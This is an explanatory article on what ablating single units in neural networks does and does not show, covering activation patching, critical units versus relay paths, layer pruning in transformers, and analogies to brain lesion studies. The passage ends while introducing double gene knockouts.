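# When removing one unit harms a neural network: telling a critical unit from a critical path

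## What does removing one unit from a network measure?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers used in these steps, called weights, until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the steps by hand, there is no description of what each part of the network does. To find out, researchers often borrow a method from neuroscience called ablation, in which they disable one part and measure how much worse the network performs. This drop in performance is easy to measure but harder to interpret than it seems.

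### The parts of a network

Most neural networks are organized in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The smallest part of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce a number called its activation. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, the network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

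Many image classifiers use convolutional layers instead. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a map of where some pattern occurs, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps a wheel in a late one. Each map is called a channel, and one layer usually has dozens or hundreds of them.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which all layers pass information. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every later part of the network reads from it and adds a result back in. A final matrix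 then turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Attention heads and MLP blocks read from the stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. Its attention weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and it writes a transformed version of what it reads there into the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time and has a layer of neurons between two weight matrices. Before each block reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one large contribution also changes the size at which later blocks read all the others.

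A unit is any part of a network that a researcher can remove separately, such as a neuron, a channel, an attention head or a whole MLP block. The network's computational graph has a node for each unit and an edge wherever one unit takes another's output as input. A path is one route along the edges from input to output. In a plain layered network, edges join only neighbouring layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that whatever a unit adds to a transformer's residual stream can influence any later unit, so in a transformer edges also join layers that are far apart.

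A small case shows how paths multiply. Take an input x and two blocks, A and B, each of which adds its result to the stream, and suppose for simplicity that both are linear. After A the stream holds x + Ax. After B it holds

x + Ax + B(x + Ax) = x + Ax + Bx + BAx.

The four terms correspond to four paths: one around both blocks, one through A only, one through B only, and one through A and then B. Deleting A removes two of them. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives this count for image classifiers with this kind of wiring. Real blocks are not linear, so the output does not split into a sum with one term per path, but the paths are the same.

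### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a unit, a researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the unit's activation with a value that does not carry its usual information, and lets everything downstream compute with the substitute. Zero ablation substitutes zero, mean ablation substitutes the unit's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes the unit's activation on another input drawn at random from the same set. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class all three as total ablation because the substitute is statistically independent of the current input, so the unit cannot pass on any information about that input.

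Mean ablation and zero ablation remove different things. A head's activation is its average plus a deviation specific to the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to show that mean ablation removes only the deviation, whereas zero ablation also removes the average, which later units may rely on as a constant. Some of the measured harm can therefore come from the substitute value rather than the missing information.

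Whatever the substitute, the ablation effect is a difference between two scores:

ablation effect of unit u = S(intact network) − S(network with u replaced)

Here S is a chosen performance measure, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. A positive effect means that the network did worse without the unit. When S is a loss, where lower is better, researchers usually swap the two terms, as Li and Janson do. They also score the ablated network against the intact network's predictions instead of the correct answers, so an ablation that corrects a mistake counts as damage.

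Activation patching is a more targeted form of replacement in which the new activation comes from a run on a different input. The researcher chooses the two inputs so that they differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one unit's activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the unit's activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating this for every unit shows where that information is located. Both prompts are English statements about the location of a building, so a unit that responds only to those shared properties has much the same activation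 in both runs, and patching it changes little. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation would instead identify units that track the language.

The direction of the copy matters too. Suppose a clean prompt produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted version does not. Copying a unit's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the unit's clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, while copying the clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give quite different results.

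### The first single-unit experiments

Neuroscientists had long damaged or silenced tissue to learn what it did, but they could rarely do this one neuron at a time. Removing a single unit from an artificial network is easy. Visualisations had shown that some units respond to dog heads or bicycle wheels, and around 2018 several groups removed units to test whether those with such clear preferences mattered more than the rest. Neuroscientists had the same question about neurons.

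Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that they did not. They studied an MLP trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For each unit they computed

class selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

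where a is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and b is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the change in test loss. On MNIST the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, close to nothing. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that the loss of a selective channel tended to do less harm than the loss of an unselective one.

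That negative figure is hard to interpret because selectivity rises with depth and layers differ in how much they matter. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively from fully connected networks. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked all the neurons of a network together. When they ranked each layer separately, in networks with ReLU neurons, the more selective neurons were more important. Morcos and colleagues had also looked layer by layer, but found a negative relation in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network and none in the later ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training. In a CIFAR-10 network, they reduced it by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about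 2%. Networks can evidently learn the task without selective units, but a network that has such units may still depend on them.

Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained after a share of the labels had been randomly shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising individual images. When the researchers removed units in random order, training accuracy fell faster in the networks trained with shuffled labels. Even without shuffled labels, among 200 networks of identical design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best to new images withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst.

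In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) accepted the finding about selectivity and overall performance but thought overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting that channel to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another channel, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

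Both results can hold because, with equal numbers of test images per class, the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the falls in each class. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. Even a class that went from perfect accuracy to zero would lower it by less than 0.3 points, so removing a specialised unit could hardly have changed overall accuracy on this dataset.

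Looking at the worst-hit class risks mistaking chance for a real effect, since one of 365 classes will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by randomly rotating the layer's activations and deleting directions in the rotated space. Those deletions did less damage to their worst-hit classes than deleting actual channels did. Selectivity was also a better guide to this kind of harm, though not a strong one. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review that shares two authors with the earlier paper, puts the correlation at only about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

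In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed each neuron in turn from the first hidden layer of an MLP that classified MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, small enough to inspect neuron by neuron.

| Neuron removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
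| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | harm mainly to 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | harm mainly to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little harm anywhere |

Removing neuron 11, 13 or 18 had as little effect as removing neuron 6, and the incoming weights of all four had barely moved from their random starting values. Neuron 19 and the bed channel each serve a narrow range of inputs, yet removing neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the bed channel. Much of that gap arises because a single class makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set but only one 365th of the places test set.

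### An effect belongs to a metric and a dataset

The effect of removing a unit depends on the test images and the performance measure as well as the unit. Removing neuron 3 seriously harms the network's performance on the full MNIST test set but improves it on images of the digit 5. The performance measure matters as much as the images. Suppose removing a unit lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 on every image. Accuracy does not change, because the correct class is still the most probable, but log loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51. A researcher who measured accuracy would call the unit irrelevant, while one who measured log loss would call it important, and both would have measured correctly.

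Choosing a dataset is harder for language models because they do so many different things. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five chosen attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. A researcher who tested only general tasks would have overlooked the five chosen heads.

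The opposite mistake is to read a large fall on one task as proof that the removed units are specific to that task. Li and Subramani located the attention heads and MLP blocks that most affected each of six tasks in five language models, then measured how removing each task's set affected the other tasks. With one of their two methods for locating the sets, performance on a task fell on average only 0.7 points more when they removed its own set than when they removed another task's, so the units were about as important to the other tasks as to their own.

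The measured drop in performance depends on how the network is wired, even when a researcher has fixed the metric and the dataset and tested other tasks for comparison. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports the results of deleting whole layers from two CIFAR-10 classifiers. VGG, a plain layered network, fell to chance accuracy whichever layer was removed. In a 110-layer residual network, where each block adds its result to a running stream, removing a single block usually had little effect. Every path through VGG crosses every layer, so deleting any layer cuts all the paths, regardless of how much that layer computed.

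The number of paths through a unit does not explain the effect of removing it either. The small MNIST network has 784 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 1,568,000 paths from pixel to output, and each neuron in its first hidden layer lies on exactly one twentieth of them. Yet removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing neuron 6 lowered it by 1.4. What the paths carry must matter, but a single ablation effect does not reveal where along a path the valuable information arose. For example, the bed channel in AlexNet follows four other convolutional layers. It may combine their edges and textures into a feature that identifies a bed, or an earlier channel may have done that already and the bed channel may only pass the result along. Removing the bed channel would lower bedroom accuracy in either case.

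## Why does the same fall in performance fit both a critical unit and a critical path?

A channel in AlexNet is too complicated for inspection to show whether the unit or the path is critical. Two networks small enough to work through by hand show why both explanations predict the same fall in performance.

### Two networks with the same ablation effect

Both networks receive two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and both should give a high output only when both features are present. In a picture, a might stand for a mattress and b for a headboard. In the direct network, unit u combines the features itself:

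u = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = 0.2 + 0.8u.

The sum a + b − 1 is positive only when a and b are both 1, so u computes the logical AND of the two features. In the chain network an earlier unit e does that work, u copies e, and a later unit v copies u:

e = ReLU(a + b − 1), u = e, v = u, y = 0.2 + 0.8v.

When both input features are present, u = 1 and y = 1.0 in both networks. Setting u to zero lowers y to 0.2 in each, an ablation effect of 0.8. In the chain network, removing e or v instead of u has the same effect.

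On each of the four possible inputs, u has the same activation in both networks, and if a researcher replaces that activation with any number c, both networks output 0.2 + 0.8c. A researcher who only records u, replaces u and measures y therefore cannot tell the networks apart, even with more data or a better metric. The networks differ in what u takes as input, and to find that out a researcher has to examine or change something other than u.

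The chain network also shows that ablation effects can't be read as each unit's share of the output. The individual effects of removing e, u and v add up to 2.4, although y never rises more than 0.8 above its floor. If the chain had ten copying units in a row instead of two, removing any one of its eleven units would have the full effect, even though only one of them would compute anything.

In large models, researchers also do not know in advance what a unit carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for attention heads necessary for language models to answer particular kinds of question, such as adding or subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock questions by 1.875, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 0.15. The largest fall on any other kind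 of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of question from the activations of such heads.

Quirke tested whether the head represents "add these times", as these results suggest, by copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head was evidently carrying something general about the prompt rather than the choice of operation. Other heads may still hold an operation, because Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the combinations of model and question type, and such a test can miss content. Even a successful transfer would not answer the present question, because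 it would show what a unit carries but not which unit computed it. Copying u = 1 into a run where u should be 0 raises y to 1.0 in both the direct network and the chain network.

### Importance as three separate questions

"Is this unit important?" can mean at least three things.

The fall in performance can mean that the unit is indispensable, in the sense that the network as it is wired fails at the behaviour without it, whatever the reason. Ablation tests this directly.

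Performance can fall because every path carrying information the behaviour depends on passes through the unit. The unit then acts like what graph theorists call a cut vertex, a node whose removal breaks a connected graph into separate pieces. Here, removing the unit separates the input features from the output.

The distinction can also be about what the unit does with its inputs. A computing unit combines or changes them in a way the behaviour needs, while a relay passes on what earlier units computed without adding anything the behaviour needs.

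In both toy networks, u is indispensable and is also a cut vertex, but a unit can be indispensable without being a cut vertex. Suppose p copies a, q copies b, and a later unit r computes ReLU(p + q − 1), with y = 0.2 + 0.8r. Removing p lowers y from 1.0 to 0.2, even though the path from b through q to the output is intact. The behaviour depends on both branches, so p and q are each indispensable, but neither is a cut vertex because the other still connects the input to the output.

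| Unit | Indispensable? | On every useful path? | Computing unit or relay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u in the direct network | yes | yes | computing unit |
| e in the chain network | yes | yes | computing unit |
| u in the chain network | yes | yes | relay |
| p in the branched network | yes | no | relay |
| one of two duplicate AND units, either of which is enough | no | no | computing unit |

A researcher would detect the duplicate in the last row only by removing both copies together. Removing a cut vertex can also have no measurable effect on a badly chosen dataset. For example, if b is always absent, u is always 0, so setting u to zero changes nothing.

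Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether the important neurons in a tiny network, evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders, mattered in themselves or only because of their connections. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. When they removed neurons one at a time, two input neurons stood out as important. They then cut the connections one at a time and traced each neuron's importance to a single outgoing connection.

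But the most damaging cut was to the loop that fed neuron 0's output back to itself, even though removing neuron 0 altogether, along with all 11 of its connections, had done almost no harm. A list of important neurons was therefore a poor guide to the important connections. Presumably neuron 0 sends misleading signals when it loses its loop, and removing the neuron stops those signals.

### The bypass test

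A researcher can test whether an indispensable unit is a relay by removing it and feeding its input directly to the unit or output that normally receives its activation. If this restores the behaviour, the unit was a relay.

In the chain network, this means connecting e to v. Since u only copied e, v receives the same value as before and y is correct on every input. In the direct network, u feeds the output, which takes one number, but u has two inputs. The researcher might pass the output a alone, or the sum a + b.

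| a, b | Correct y | Chain network, e handed to v | Direct network, a handed over | Direct network, a + b handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the bottom row, handing over a alone restores the direct network perfectly on the input studied so far, so a researcher who tested only that input would wrongly call u a relay. The error appears only when a is present without b. No other weighting of the two features would match u on every input. Suppose the output receives αa + βb + γ. To match u when both features are absent, γ must be 0. To match it when only one is present, α and β must also be 0. But then the output receives 0 when both are present, where it should receive 1. The AND needs a non-linear step, and in the direct network only u supplies one.

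Whether a unit is a relay therefore depends on the set of inputs. If mattresses and headboards only appeared together, a would equal a AND b on every image, and even u in the direct network would be a relay for that dataset. This is a reason to run the test on inputs that include images with one feature but not the other.

The test is harder to apply in a trained network, mainly because a unit and its reader may use different formats. Suppose that u multiplies e by five and v divides by five. u does nothing that the behaviour needs, but handing e straight to v gives v = 0.2 and y = 0.36, so the test fails. The researcher then has to put a translator, fitted on examples, between e and v, and judge how powerful it may be. A translator that can compute AND would also restore the direct network, and a flexible enough one would make every unit pass as a relay. A linear map is a reasonable compromise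 because it can rescale and mix numbers but cannot compute an AND.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, in effect ran this test on whole stretches of language models, although their aim was to make the models smaller. They chose a run of n consecutive transformer blocks whose removal looked least harmful, judging by how little the residual stream changed from one end to the other. They then fitted a single matrix T to stand in for the run. In the simplest version T minimises

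‖(M·T + Y) − L‖²,

where M is the output of the last MLP before the gap, Y is the stream to which that output is added, and L is the stream as it stood after the n blocks. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B taken out and a version of T fitted to match directions instead of distances, the model kept 92.5% of its average score on ten benchmarks, with no retraining.

The average conceals large differences between tests. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved, from 46.8% to 46.4%. On CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, it fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. On CMNLI, where the model picks one of three options, it stayed at 33.0%, but guessing would score the same, so the model had no measurable ability to lose. The same blocks were close to a relay for MMLU but did something less replaceable for the idioms. T also works on each token position separately, so it could not replace whatever the attention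 heads in the missing blocks had been moving between positions. MMLU scores hardly depended on that information.

An attention head that copies information unchanged from an earlier word to the current one relays the content, but it also computes which word to copy from. A researcher who bypasses the head by supplying the right word's information directly has already made that selection, so it is better to treat the two jobs separately. Many units also send their output to several later parts of the network. A researcher who wants to bypass a unit for only one of them, while the rest receive their usual input, needs path patching.

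### Why the difference matters if both units are indispensable

If a network fails without a relay, that relay is important by any ordinary standard. An engineer who wants a smaller network must keep the relay or build a bypass, and someone who wants to disable the behaviour can do so at the relay as effectively as anywhere else.

The two explanations make different claims about what the unit does, so they lead to different predictions. Suppose that someone wants the network to respond when either feature is present. In the direct network, they can change the constant in u from −1 to 0, so that u responds to one feature, and cap its activation at 1. In the chain network, no change to how u treats its input can achieve this, because unit e outputs 0 both when one feature is present and when neither is, so u receives the same input in both cases. A researcher who had concluded from the ablation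 that "u computes the AND" would edit the wrong unit in the chain network.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, a machine that engineers understand completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. Some transistors stopped only one game when disabled, but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that a particular game happens to need. Many of these transistors are true computing units, but what they compute is nothing like the behaviour that stops without them.

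### How the wiring sets the odds

Some networks are much more likely than others to contain units that the whole network depends on. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* explains VGG's greater fragility in the layer-deletion experiment by counting paths. Deleting one layer leaves no path through VGG, while deleting one block leaves half the paths through the 54-block residual network.

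However, the experiment was closer to a bypass test than to a cut. When *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* removes a block, y = x + f(x) becomes y = x, so the next block receives the deleted block's input. The VGG network had 15 layers with 128 channels each, so the researchers could remove any layer and connect its neighbours. There too, the next layer received the deleted layer's input, but accuracy still fell to chance. This could mean that every VGG layer computes something indispensable. It could equally mean that each layer's output is in a format that only the next layer can use, in which case converting the deleted layer's input into that format might have preserved some of the performance. A residual network needs this conversion less because all its blocks add to the same running sum.

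Counting paths does not fully explain the robustness either, because the paths evidently carry very unequal amounts of the signal. If they carried equal amounts, deleting one block should hurt, since it removes half the paths. For most blocks, though, the error hardly changed. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the resolution of the image maps, whose deletion did more harm. Deleting ten blocks left about one path in a thousand, yet the error rate was still only around 0.2. Most of the training signal in the 110-layer network came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which use roughly 5 to 17 of the 54 blocks. Any one block lies on k/54 of the paths that use k blocks, so it lies on only about 9% to 31% of these. If the paths that matter in training also matter in use, deleting a block removes much less than half of them.

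*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion experiment on a transformer and favours a different explanation, that neighbouring layers hold much the same representation. On this view, a block is dispensable because it changes little, regardless of how many paths bypass it. Both explanations are probably partly right, and we can't distinguish between them by deletion alone.

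The transformer had one crucial layer, the first. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The language models they tested generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy when one layer was removed or two neighbouring layers were swapped, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. The first layer is indispensable even though it is not a cut vertex, since the residual stream runs around it as it does around the others. Lad and colleagues infer that it finishes encoding the tokens, which would mean that every later layer depends on its contribution.

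A large effect from removing an early layer is especially ambiguous because many layers follow it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, removed layers one by one from three language models answering multiple-choice questions. They also converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for the answer options, to find where the right answer first scored highest. In Llama3-8B this happened at layer 18. Removing layers after that point did little harm, while removing earlier ones made performance collapse. Models in which the right answer emerged later also tolerated less pruning (a correlation of −0.96). Shi and colleagues conclude that the early layers are scaffolding for the decision. But their procedure tended to remove late layers first, so the network had already lost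 layers by the time it reached the early ones. A disturbance in an early layer also passes through more layers before the output. The early layers may well do essential work, but their position alone would make them look more important than late ones.

It helps to measure what happens between the removed part and the output. In the chain network, removing e changes u and v as well as y, whereas removing v changes only y. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied this idea to Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

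‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖,

where c is what the later layer normally adds to the stream and c′ is what it adds when the earlier one is missing. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the model's output about as much. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction side by side, each largely independent of the others, instead of forming links in a chain. The evidence comes mostly from ten school mathematics problems. It also looks at odds with the finding that late layers are easy to remove, but Csordás and colleagues measured changes in output probabilities while Shi and colleagues measured whether the right option won. A layer can shift the probabilities considerably without changing the winner.

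### The same problem in brain research

Neurologists faced this ambiguity long before neural network researchers did. If damage to a region impairs a patient's speech, the region may produce speech, or it may carry signals between the regions that do. The traditional safeguard is the double dissociation, in which damage to region A disrupts one ability and spares another, while damage to region B does the reverse. This rules out that one task is just harder than the other or that any brain damage would disrupt both. Researchers have usually gone further and assigned each ability to the region whose loss disrupts it.

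A double dissociation does not show that the removed units do the computing. For example, two copies of the chain network could run side by side, one detecting beds and the other detecting waterfalls. Removing the copying unit u from each in turn would produce a perfect double dissociation, even though both units only pass a signal on. This would show that the two behaviours use separate paths at that point, but not where either network does its computing.

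Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, used a simulation of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex to test the rules by which researchers had inferred function from lesions. They damaged one part of the simulated network at a time, recorded how activity fell elsewhere, and applied each rule to the results. Every conventional rule, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. An earlier companion work, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (1999), *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference*, found the same problem with single and double dissociations in models of how animals turn towards a stimulus. The underlying difficulty is that a deficit may show only that the damaged region contributes to a hierarchy of dependent functions, as Zavaglia, Forkert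 and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*.

Young and colleagues found that lesion effects did reveal which structures contributed to which functions in a simple model whose wiring they knew. They describe knowledge of the connections as necessary but not sufficient, and the toy networks support this. A wiring diagram shows that u in the chain network has a single input and so cannot be combining two features, but telling whether e computes AND or OR also requires the weights.

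Brain lesions are also much less precise than ablations. A stroke damages whatever a blocked artery supplied, so irrelevant tissue tends to be lost along with critical tissue. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, took scans of 581 patients and invented a deficit caused by damage to either of two known areas. The standard lesion-mapping method placed the critical spot mostly outside both areas, in a different lobe. Artificial networks don't have this particular problem because a researcher can remove a single unit.

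A lesion can also cut axons (the long fibres that carry signals between neurons) that only pass through the damaged region. The best-known case involves the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. For decades, researchers removed it from monkeys by suction (aspiration). Afterwards, the monkeys were slow to adapt when the reward was switched from one object in a pair to the other, and they lost their usual fear of snakes. The accepted explanation was that the orbitofrontal cortex inhibits outdated responses and regulates emotion.

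Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, made lesions of the same extent with an excitotoxin, a chemical that kills neurons in the region but spares fibres passing through it. They compared seven monkeys with these lesions to three from earlier work whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by aspiration, and to healthy controls.

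| Test | After aspiration | After excitotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting when the rewarded object switches | impaired | normal |
| Fear of a toy snake | reduced | normal |
| Avoiding objects linked to a food the monkey has just eaten its fill of | impaired | impaired |

The two groups were equally impaired on the third test, so it is hard to argue that the excitotoxin just caused a weaker lesion. The third test is also not simply the most sensitive of the three, because damage to a neighbouring region is known to impair switching but leave the response to a devalued food intact.

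Rudebeck and colleagues then used aspiration to remove only a narrow strip at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex in three monkeys, which brought back both classic deficits. The strip contained neurons as well as fibres, so we cannot tell from this experiment alone which mattered. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* gives some reason for caution about attributing the deficits to fibres, because grey matter changed prominently in this rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex and the adjoining insula when nine macaques learned to cope with switched rewards. The case for fibres rests more on the contrast between aspiration and excitotoxin.

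Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, later found direct signs of cut fibres. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by aspiration on one side of the brain in three macaques, then stained the tissue for an enzyme that marks fibres that use acetylcholine as a transmitter. The front of the anterior cingulate cortex, a separate region, had less of the stain on the operated side. The striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local neurons, showed no difference. They did not test behaviour, so it is still unknown whether losing these fibres causes the classic deficits.

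An excitotoxin acts on brain tissue roughly as the bypass test acts on a unit. Both stop local computation but let passing signals through. In a transformer, the residual stream corresponds to the passing fibres. Zeroing an attention head is like using an excitotoxin in that it removes only what that head adds to the stream. Overwriting the stream at some layer is like aspiration because it erases what every earlier unit has added, so a large effect may have nothing to do with that layer's own computation.

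## What does removing several units at once add?

Removing units one at a time makes duplicate AND units look useless and counts the same loss three times in the chain network. Both errors occur because a unit's effect depends on which other units are present, and removing several units together measures that dependence.

### The interaction of two units

Write E(u) and E(v) for the separate ablation effects of two units, and E(u, v) for the effect of removing both. Their interaction is

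I(u, v) = E(u, v) − E(u) − E(v).

An interaction is positive if removing two units together does more harm than the two single removals added together, and negative if it does less. Four small networks show the basic cases, on an input where every feature is present and the intact output is 1.0.

| Arrangement | Remove first unit | Remove second unit | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
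| Chain: e computes the AND, u copies e | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Independent contributors: y = 0.3 + 0.3s + 0.4t | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mutual backups: two duplicate AND units, either of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Two branches: p copies a, q copies b, and a later unit computes the AND | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The chain and the two branches give identical numbers, although e and u lie on one path while p and q lie on two. The output alone cannot distinguish them on this input, so the researcher has to measure one unit's activation while the other is removed. In the chain, removing e changes u from 1 to 0. In the branched network, removing either p or q leaves the other at 1. The researcher has to test both removals, because removing u from the chain leaves e unchanged. In a transformer, almost any removal slightly changes later activations, if only through layer normalisation,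 so the size of the change matters. The ratio that Csordás and colleagues used to compare layers would work here too.

This check shows which unit feeds the other, but not which one combines the two features. If e passed both features on unchanged and u combined them, every number in the first row would stay the same, and removing e would still silence u.

Averaging over a dataset can also hide an interaction. Suppose two units form a chain on half the images and back each other up on the other half. Removing either unit alone has an average effect of 0.4, and removing both has an average effect of 0.8, so the average interaction is zero and the units look independent.

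### Interactions that come from the measuring scale

Performance can fall only to about chance, which limits how much harm removing several units can show. The small MNIST network that Meyes and colleagues studied started at 94.6% accuracy, and guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, so it had roughly 85 points to lose. Two unrelated units that each lower accuracy by 50 points when removed alone could lower it by only about 85 when removed together. The resulting interaction of −15 points would come from this limit rather than from any connection between the units. If the first removal already brings a network down to chance, as removing any layer did in VGG, accuracy can't be used to measure the effect of a second. A researcher can get around this by weakening units instead of removing them, or by measuring a difference between logits, which can keep falling after accuracy has reached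 chance.

Measuring accuracy can also make units appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the correct digit leads its nearest rival by 1.0 logits, and each of two units contributes 0.6 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays right. Removing both puts the correct digit 0.2 behind, so the answer is wrong. The two effects on the lead add exactly, but the answer becomes wrong only when both units are removed, as it would if each unit backed up the other.

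Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of neurons from the network's first hidden layer. They took a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects as a sign that two neurons represent the same features. Neurons 4 and 16 showed the largest excess. When neurons 12 and 19 were both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6 that it had still classified correctly after either single removal. Some gains were also more than additive. Recognition of the digit 5 improved by 3.14 points without neuron 5 and by 0.45 without neuron 10, but by 5.16 without both. The single effects therefore do not predict the joint effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that the neurons duplicate each other, because two neurons that each supply part of the correct class's lead over the others would produce the same pattern. Repeating the comparison with logits would help to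 distinguish these explanations.

### Double knockouts in genes and in a worm

Geneticists met the same problem when they began to delete genes. They call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another. The extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both. Such pairs interest cancer researchers because a drug that blocks one gene's product may kill tumour cells that already lack the other gene, while sparing healthy cells.

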